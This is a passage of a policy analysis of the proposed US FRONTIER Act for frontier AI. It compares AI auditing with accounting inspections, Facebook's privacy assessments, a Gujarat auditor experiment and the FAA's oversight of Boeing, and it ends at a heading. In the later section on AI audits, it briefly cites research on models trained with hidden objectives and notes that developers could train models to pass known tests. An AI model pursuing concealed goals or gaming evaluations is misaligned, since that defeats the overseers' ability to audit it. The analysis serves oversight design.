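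If the opinion is that the planned fixes are inadequate, the process largely stops. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, which may confirm that the safeguards are still inadequate. The attorney general can seek penalties for missing reports, blocked access or material misstatements. But the bill does not expressly require developers to carry out the IVO's recommendations, or expressly authorize anyone to order a fix before the risk becomes imminent. A developer that honestly reported plans to fix only half the problem might have complied with the law.

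An energetic Under Secretary could try to close this gap with either of two rules, though each would face a lawsuit. The first would build on the requirement that the licensing rules cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". That might mean action by developers, though the phrase appears in a list about auditors. The second, which might work better, would require every framework to include a promise to carry out an IVO's recommendations. Developers must comply with their frameworks, so breaking the promise would carry a penalty.

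Without such a rule, the pressure to fix a known weakness would come mainly from publicity. The developer must publish a redacted assessment within 30 days, and customers might read it. Lawyers for someone the model later harmed might read it too, since the bill preserves generally applicable state law, under which that person could sue. This gives the developer a real reason to fix the weakness, but a developer under commercial pressure may discount a lawsuit that could be years away.

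### Three rules, 180 days and no budget

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules: the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework requires new disclosures. Each rule must go through public notice and comment. A 60-day comment period would leave 120 days for everything else, including appointing the Under Secretary. The White House's regulatory review office can also take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final, so two full reviews would use up all 180 days.

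The bill sets no consequence for missing these deadlines. Agencies often miss such deadlines, as the Environmental Protection Agency did under the 2016 chemicals law. Someone with standing could ask a court to order the agency to issue a rule, but the court would usually just set a new timetable. The harm would depend on which of the three rules was late. Without framework rules, developers would write less detailed frameworks. Without criteria for changes, they would decide for themselves when a modified model needs a new public report. Without licensing rules, the IVO system would not start.

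One line in the bill's definitions section creates the office that must do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring power. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. The Under Secretary can charge developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration, so the fees could not pay for someone to read an IVO's report.

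Congress could still appropriate money later, and the Commerce Department could lend staff. But the new office would have to compete with the department's other programs, and the offices that lent staff would want them back. If ten companies each had an IVO, the new office would receive at least 20 assessments a year, along with annual audits, quarterly risk summaries and incident reports. CAISI's $10 million would pay for a few dozen people, who might keep up with the reading but would struggle to write three contested rules at the same time.

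The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. According to the LessWrong post, all other under secretaries of commerce need confirmation, and the difference may be a drafting accident. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary, and the July bill seems to have moved that director's duties to an official with a more senior title. A secretary who disliked the audits could appoint someone who shared that view. The Under Secretary's independence would also depend on the law on presidential removal, as it does for other federal regulators.

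### Who can sue

Neither the Under Secretary nor an IVO can fine a developer. The US attorney general must sue for a penalty, so the Commerce and Justice Departments have to cooperate. Commerce may have the technical evidence, but Justice has the lawyers, and a case can fail if either department gives it low priority.

State attorneys general could enforce the Act during a federal lapse. Those who opt in receive incident and assessment reports. They can sue for the same penalties over transparency, audits, incident reports and IVO duties, and can ask a court to order compliance. An IVO may also refer violations directly to them. A state with good lawyers could bring these cases because an IVO's report would supply much of the technical knowledge that the state lacks.

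But states opt in under regulations that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" issue. If the Under Secretary never issues them, a state could try opting in by letter, and a developer would surely contest the state's right to sue. The US attorney general can also take over by suing, since a federal lawsuit pauses any state suit over the same violations and blocks new ones while it is pending. If the federal government then settled for a small sum in a binding judgment, the states would probably lose their claims. Only the federal government can enforce emergency orders.

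The general federal deadline for a civil-penalty suit is five years from the violation, which is longer than a presidential term, so a new administration could pursue some violations that the last one ignored if the evidence survives. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment records for at least five years, but the penalty clause does not cover this duty, apparently because of a lettering error.

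### What a violation would cost

The usual maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, the same daily figure as in the June draft. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. Suppose it commits in its framework to a month of dangerous-capability tests before each release, then skips them to release a model 30 days early. If all its revenue in that month depended on the new model, the early release would be worth about $4.1 billion, while the maximum fine for one violation lasting 30 days would be $30 million.

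That overstates the gain, because most customers would have kept paying for the old model. But even if the new model raised revenue by only 10 percent, the company would earn an extra $411 million, nearly 14 times the fine. Before costs, skipping the tests pays if the new model adds more than about 0.7 percent to revenue. The company might also escape punishment, and with the invented one-in-three odds of a penalty used earlier, the expected fine falls to $10 million.

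The attorney general could seek a larger penalty by counting more than one violation, such as breaking the framework, knowingly giving false information about the tests in the model's public report, and denying records to an IVO. Three violations could cost the company $90 million over 30 days and nearly $1.1 billion over a year. The company might argue that skipping a test is one event, while the government would argue that the violation continues until the company runs the test. A court could also order the company to run the tests, which might disrupt its plans more than any fine.

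Violating an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. At the maximum, a single violation lasting 30 days would cost a company $300 million, still less than the $411 million gain in the example. But anyone who willfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years. Executives would presumably give the risk of prison more weight than a fine their company pays.

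Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than all the civil penalties. If a scandal cut the value of a $500 billion company by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. Large business customers might also hesitate to use a model whose developer had lied about testing. These losses can occur even if the government never wins a case, as long as somebody discovers the violation and makes it public.

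### Penalties and rules in court

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to sue in court for penalties, so those penalties do not depend on the outcome of a dispute over when agencies can impose fines themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to fine someone for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the defendant to a jury. Appeals courts then disagreed about how broadly the ruling applies. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million Federal Communications Commission penalty against AT&T, while the Second Circuit upheld a similar one against Verizon, and the Supreme Court took up the dispute.

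This makes the penalties legally safer but slower to collect. A jury might have to hear experts from both sides and decide whether a laboratory's tests matched the ones it had promised. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the judge would then set the amount. The bill sets a maximum but no minimum and lists no factors for the judge to consider, so the fine could be far below $1 million a day. But *Jarkesy* concerns penalties, so it should not stop the Commerce Department from suspending a model by its own order.

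*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) matters more for the rules. It ended a forty-year practice in which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They must still respect a choice that Congress expressly gave to an agency, as long as the agency stays within the authority it was given and explains its reasoning. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on technical and factual questions in environmental reviews.

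The framework rules should hold up fairly well in court, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements. An IVO licensing rule that specified how to test for biological risk would rest on similarly explicit authority. A rule declaring every escape from a test environment a "loss of control" would be more vulnerable, because a judge could read the term more narrowly. A rule that treated "corrective action" as a duty on developers would be vulnerable for the same reason. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and developers' lawyers would probably cite that description.

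A developer might be able to wait until the government enforces a rule before challenging it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can dispute an agency's reading of a statute in a later enforcement case unless Congress has barred such challenges. The FRONTIER Act bars them for final emergency orders but not for the Under Secretary's regulations. The government could therefore spend two years proving that a company broke a rule and then have the judge hold that the rule was invalid. Congress could prevent much of this by defining the disputed terms itself and requiring companies to challenge rules promptly.

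### What the November proposals would change

Trahan's revised version would address several of these weaknesses. It would let officials issue corrective orders requiring better safeguards before a danger became imminent. In the biological misuse example, the developer could no longer stop at describing a partial fix. This is probably the most useful change, though officials would still have to use the power.

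The government would also assign evaluators to developers. This would remove much of the evaluators' commercial reason to be lenient, but it would shift considerable influence to the officials who make the assignments. Those officials would need to know which evaluators were competent and resist companies' requests for a friendly one.

A Senate-confirmed head would have more standing within the Commerce Department, and senators could question the nominee about enforcement in public. But confirmation can take months, so if the 180-day deadlines stay in the bill, much of that time could pass before the office had a permanent leader. None of the changes described here, including Senate confirmation, would provide money for staff.

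Changing the preemption from a ceiling to a floor would matter most while the federal system was getting started. The July bill doesn't delay its preemption clause, so the clause would take effect on signature, a year before the framework and audit duties. The clause bars "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether "new" covers state laws already in force. Trahan's July summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. If courts agreed that the clause covers those laws, developers could spend a year without state or federal audit duties, and longer if Congress never funded the office. Under a floor, the state laws would still apply in the meantime.

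The SAFE AI Act, the other House proposal for a floor, is harder to assess because the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs has released only an outline. Many of the July bill's weaknesses are in its exact wording, such as the fee that covers only registration and the IVO duty that begins only after a first license. An outline can describe strong oversight without settling such details. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is six months longer than the wait for the FRONTIER Act's frameworks and audits. If the president signed it in July 2027, most of its requirements would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

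## Supervising private auditors: accounting, privacy and pollution

Auditors under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a reason to be lenient, because developers would choose and probably pay them. Accounting has the same conflict of interest, as public companies have chosen and paid their auditors since federal law began to require outside audits in the 1930s. Regulators have also relied on company-paid auditors to check privacy at Facebook and pollution from Indian factories.

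### A regulator for accountants

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding billions of dollars of debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. According to Demetrios Logothetis, who now heads the federal audit regulator, Andersen's specialists knew what the accounting should have been and told the partner in charge, who ignored them (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*).

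Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the act gave the choice to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. And it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

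An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board can fine a firm, bar individual accountants or revoke the registration. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. In 2024 its staff visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

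Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they still suspect a problem after discussing it, they send the firm a written comment, and the firm can respond. The board publishes the most serious findings, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes them within a year, which gives the firm a reason to fix them quickly.

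The PCAOB gets its funding from an annual levy on public companies and brokers, not from Congress. The levy came to $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The law requires the board to pay its staff at levels comparable to the private sector. The board has more than 500 inspectors, according to a board member's budget statement. Its 2026 budget of $362.1 million is about 36 times that of CAISSI.

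### What the deficiency rates measure

The most widely used measure of the board's findings is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion on the company's accounts, or on its controls over financial reporting, without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. The table combines figures for all inspected firms from *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Ho, 2025) with figures for the four largest from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

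| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Inspectors seek out risky audits, so the 39 percent deficiency rate for 2024 does not describe all American audits. The rate can rise because inspectors get better at finding risky audits, or because the economy produces more of them. The board's staff attribute the rise partly to the pandemic and the later fall to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

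Small firms do much worse. In 2024 the rate was 61 percent among firms that are outside the global networks and that the board inspects only every three years. Frequent inspection may keep the large firms careful, but they also have more money and specialists, and the figures don't show which explains the difference. More than twenty years of inspections have not made unsupported audit opinions rare.

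### KPMG and the stolen lists

An audit firm can improve its inspection results without doing better audits if it finds out in advance which ones the inspectors will review. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how KPMG did this after inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a board official who had worked on the team inspecting the firm. Before leaving the board, he copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year. At lunch on his first day, his new colleagues asked him about the inspections. Sweet later testified that the next day a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

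KPMG received the 2015 list too late to change most of the audit files, but it received the next one in time. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the board who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague now at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already signed these audits, but professional rules gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Partners had staff review the papers for seven banks on the list and suggest revisions. To hide the purpose, they told colleagues that the review was routine and covered 35 banks.

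The inspection results improved so much that the board marked two of the bank audits as models worth studying. KPMG's cheating came to light only in 2017, after Wada leaked another list and a KPMG partner who received a warning about an inspection grew suspicious. Others at the firm reported it to management, which told the board. The board then inspected ten other KPMG bank audits in place of the compromised ones. It found deficiencies in six, all in the auditing of loan losses, an area in which the board had found no fault with the doctored files.

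KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Prosecutors also won convictions and guilty pleas against several of the people involved. But after an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not government property, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were "property", which their fraud case required, according to King & Spalding. A judge threw out convictions and guilty pleas in early 2024, as Jarvis (2024) reported in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*. Congress could avoid the same problem in AI by making it a separate crime to leak or use confidential audit plans.

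Large firms also have a legal way to prepare for inspections. Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, told investors in April that firms work out which clients the board is likely to inspect and "send an army of people" to review those files. This may improve the riskiest audits, which is partly the point of inspection, but it makes the inspected audits unrepresentative of the rest.

### The board under new management

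In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that also included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed both provisions. The board then changed a great deal without any new law.

The SEC appoints the board's members and, since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, can remove them without giving a reason. Erica Williams, the chair under President Biden, left in July 2025. By early 2026 the SEC had replaced most of the board, and Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that four of the five members were removed. Logothetis took over as chair in February.

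The SEC must also approve the budget, so a levy protects the board from Congress's yearly spending fights but not from the president's appointees. The 2026 budget was 9.4 percent below the previous year's. It cut the expected headcount from 864 to 817 and the chair's salary by 52 percent, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, pending the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12 percent below the 2025 budget, before inflation. The cut is moderate, and the board still has far more money and staff than any AI regulator under discussion.

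Enforcement fell faster. The board completed 37 actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties in cases about audits halved to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. The consulting firm Brattle calculated that 98 percent of the board's penalties for the year came before Williams resigned, which leaves less than half a million dollars for the rest of the year. Agencies often hurry to finish cases before a chair leaves, so some of this drop is probably due to timing.

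The inspection results are harder to interpret. In August 2026 the board reported that the Big Four's deficiency rate had fallen from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives results for each firm that add up to about 20 deficient audits out of 256, compared with about 50 out of 255 the year before. EY's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

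George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved this much. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds of the overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings the inspectors had proposed. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether these two officials stepped aside from decisions about the firm.

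Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps such challenges confidential. There is also evidence against it. In 2025, before most of the new members arrived, the board's acting chair announced that early results from that year's inspections were better. The rates for BDO and Grant Thornton, two smaller firms, also fell sharply, though both stayed above 30 percent. The audits probably improved, but nobody outside the board and the SEC can tell by how much. An AI law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish how many findings its leaders removed and why, even if the details stayed secret.

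Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use reviews of individual audits mainly as "validation", as Bramwell (2026) reports in *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*. Logothetis argues, fairly, that Andersen failed because of its system, but a firm's partners can ignore procedures that are excellent on paper. In June the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. That would remove a check on those controls just as inspectors come to rely on them more.

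In November, however, the board set up five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026), and Logothetis has said that he doesn't want to review fewer audits. The statute also limits how far any chair can reduce oversight, because it requires the board to inspect every large firm each year and issue a public report on each one. But it sets no minimum for findings or fines, both of which changed quickly. The FRONTIER Act sets no similar schedule for the government to inspect the auditors it licenses.

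### Facebook's privacy assessor

The accounting board at least checks the auditors' work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a cheaper approach with Facebook. It had accused the company of deceiving users about privacy, and its 2012 settlement order required Facebook to run a privacy program and hire an outside professional to assess it. The first assessment covered 180 days and the later ones two years each, for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC as the assessor, with the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

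Facebook described its own privacy controls in areas such as security, user consent and outside app developers. PwC interviewed staff, read documents and tested samples to see whether those controls operated as described. The order also required an opinion on whether the program protected users' privacy, but PwC started from Facebook's own description. It was not looking for misuse of data that had already left the company.

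In 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data from roughly 270,000 people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million in all by Facebook's later estimate. The academic who built the quiz passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends and relied mainly on developers' promises to follow its policy, so the data could leave without any listed control failing.

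Facebook knew about the transfer by December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that the privacy controls were working effectively. The redacted public version of that assessment does not mention Cambridge Analytica. The scandal broke in March 2018 because of journalists and a whistleblower.

PwC had noticed a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. *The New York Times* reported in November 2018 that PwC had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to user data followed Facebook's rules. That passage was blacked out in the public copy. The FTC had the full report and took no public action over it. A more independent assessor might have written a stronger warning, but someone at the FTC would still have needed the time and inclination to pursue it.

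The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which a court approved in 2020, imposed a $5 billion penalty, about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue. The assessor must now do its own sampling and testing and may not rely primarily on what management says. Facebook still pays the assessor, but an independent committee of its board must approve the assessor's appointment and removal, and the FTC must also approve the choice. Facebook must tell the FTC about incidents affecting 500 or more users, and its chief executive must personally certify compliance.

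The new arrangement seems to have worked better. In 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor, no longer PwC, had found gaps in the privacy program serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Meta, formerly Facebook, disputed the FTC's case and fought its attempt to tighten the order. The White House accord on AI is closer to the 2012 order because it doesn't specify how much the assessor may accept without checking.

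### An experiment in Gujarat

These cases don't clearly show how much it matters who pays the auditor, because regulators changed several things over many years and nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved without the changes. An experiment in India provides much better evidence. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, has required its most polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The state already had safeguards that looked sensible, such as required qualifications for auditors and a limit on how many plants each could take.

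Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
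2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was well above the usual market price.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Unusually many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that many auditors invented them. A proper audit also cost more than plants typically paid, so an honest auditor would have had trouble competing.

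The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reporting and that Gujarat did not simply have dishonest or incompetent auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a plant in the middle of the distribution down to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and tended to do so only in extreme cases.

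The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them together. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less, since an auditor could still have saved money by making up the numbers instead of visiting the plant. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and plants might have found new ways to collude over a longer period. Still, Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015.

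### What AI audits could borrow

Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Congress could charge each large developer a fee, as it does with the accounting levy, and have the government pay the auditors. If ten developers paid $5 million each, the pool would hold $50 million a year. Auditors would then receive the same fee whether their findings were favorable or unfavorable. A pool would help even if only two auditors existed.

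Random assignment is harder because it works best when auditors are interchangeable. A Gujarat engineer could measure soot at one chimney about as well as at another. But perhaps a dozen organizations worldwide have a public record of testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities, and some of these are government bodies or specialize in a single risk. Many also have research grants or contracts from the companies they would audit, or former colleagues who work there. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

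After excluding auditors with conflicts of interest, a regulator might have only one or two candidates for a given developer. It could still assign the auditor itself, as Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act propose. Most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice away from the developer. Once there are enough auditors, a lottery would also keep officials from steering a friendly auditor to a company.

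Repeat checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, provided the developer keeps the exact version the auditor tested. If ten developers each received two assessments a year, repeating the tests in a fifth of those assessments would mean four repeats a year, which even a small government center could manage. However, no instrument measures whether a company's controls are adequate, so two competent teams could honestly disagree about that.

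Paying auditors for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could lead auditors to guess what that team will conclude. It might be better to test auditors on models with known flaws. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had less access to the model and its training data. A regulator could use similar exercises to license auditors and adjust their fees. The exercises would show whether an auditor can find a planted problem, though real problems may look different.

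The accounting board can read only a sample of audits, so its list of targets is valuable enough to steal. Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator could review every assessment of the largest ones and would have no such list to protect. It would still need to keep its tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. As in accounting, the companies will offer jobs to the people who know the secrets. Congress could require auditors and inspectors to wait a year before joining a developer, but this would make auditing jobs less attractive to specialists who are already scarce.

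Scarcity also weakens the threat of revoking an auditor's license. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms, which now audit companies worth about 80 percent of the American stock market. Closing another would disrupt much of that market, and KPMG kept its registration after the scandal over the lists. If three IVOs served nine AI developers, revoking one license could leave a third of the industry without an auditor. The regulator would need smaller penalties that it could realistically use, such as fines, lower fees or bans on individual auditors, but the FRONTIER Act gives it few of these.

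More auditors will probably appear once the law guarantees them work, but training them may take years. Until then, the largest group of people who understand a developer's models will be its own staff. A regulator short of outside experts may be tempted to let those employees do some of the checking, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing's engineers.

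## Aircraft: the FAA and Boeing

For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its checking, an arrangement called delegation. Flying on American airlines became extremely safe during that time. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that flew under separate rules. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, it was meant to run a "uniform and exclusive" federal system for the nation's airspace. States do not certify airliners, so if the FAA misses a design flaw, no other American regulator is responsible for finding it.

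### How delegation works

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished plane. Boeing can't deliver a plane without an airworthiness certificate, and it typically collects most of the price on delivery.

The FAA delegates much of this work through a program called organization designation authorization (ODA), which it set up in 2005 and had fully introduced four years later. The program works roughly as follows, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the product of an 18-month investigation:

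1. The FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of employees who act on the agency's behalf.
2. For each new design, the company plans how to show that it meets the safety standards. The FAA decides which checks to delegate and should keep those on new or safety-critical features.
3. Employees in the unit review their colleagues' tests and analyses and decide whether the design complies.
4. The FAA reviews part of this work, in principle the riskiest part, and issues the type certificate.
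5. Once production starts, members of the unit may also inspect finished planes and issue airworthiness certificates.

Before this program, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with the agency directly. Under ODA, Boeing chose its own representatives, who dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing's managers. This spared the experts many routine questions. But an engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

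Delegation is attractive mainly because the FAA has so few people. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, or roughly 62 for each FAA engineer. Replacing them all with federal engineers at $200,000 each would cost $300 million a year for one manufacturer, although many of the representatives presumably had other duties.

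More money alone would not give the FAA expertise equal to Boeing's. Most federal salaries top out at about $200,000, while Boeing can add bonuses and stock. Boeing's engineers also know the plane better because they have spent years designing it. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". An AI regulator would face a wider pay gap, since senior AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year.

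### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX added larger engines to a 1967 design, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, although the plane carried two.

Boeing wanted to finish the 737 MAX quickly because its rival Airbus was selling a more efficient plane. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. A prominent new flight control feature, MCAS, threatened both aims. Boeing's staff learned a good deal about the dangers of MCAS during development, but little of that information reached the FAA.

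| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as House investigators could find, though four representatives knew |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | No sign that the representative who agreed to the plan told the agency |
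| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | The officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual that day did not know of the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations and faulty sensor data | Nothing |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result. Boeing's lawyers dispute the committee's account of the 2013 meeting and say the team agreed to keep using the name MCAS.

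Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for itself. An international panel of regulators later concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls.

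The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in February 2021 that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA did not concentrate on MCAS because Boeing had not presented it as significant.

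Boeing's representatives raised concerns about both of the faults that later brought down the planes. One asked in 2015 whether a single bad sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly, and in 2016 one raised the risk of repeated activation. Boeing reviewed the 2016 concern, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor changes. Delegation had put knowledgeable people in a position to spot the faults, but nobody required them to tell the FAA about a concern that did not involve a rule violation.

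On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people.

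The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. No American state could have grounded the plane before the FAA did.

### Pressure on Boeing's engineers and on the FAA

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. Senior managers on the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing also gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

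FAA staff also described pressure inside the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's experts on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

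Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Democratic staff wrote the House report and that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The inspector general, who is on neither party's staff, also found that the ODA structure did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

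Fines had done little to change Boeing's behavior before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, the company paid $12 million over many production and compliance problems and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. It made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

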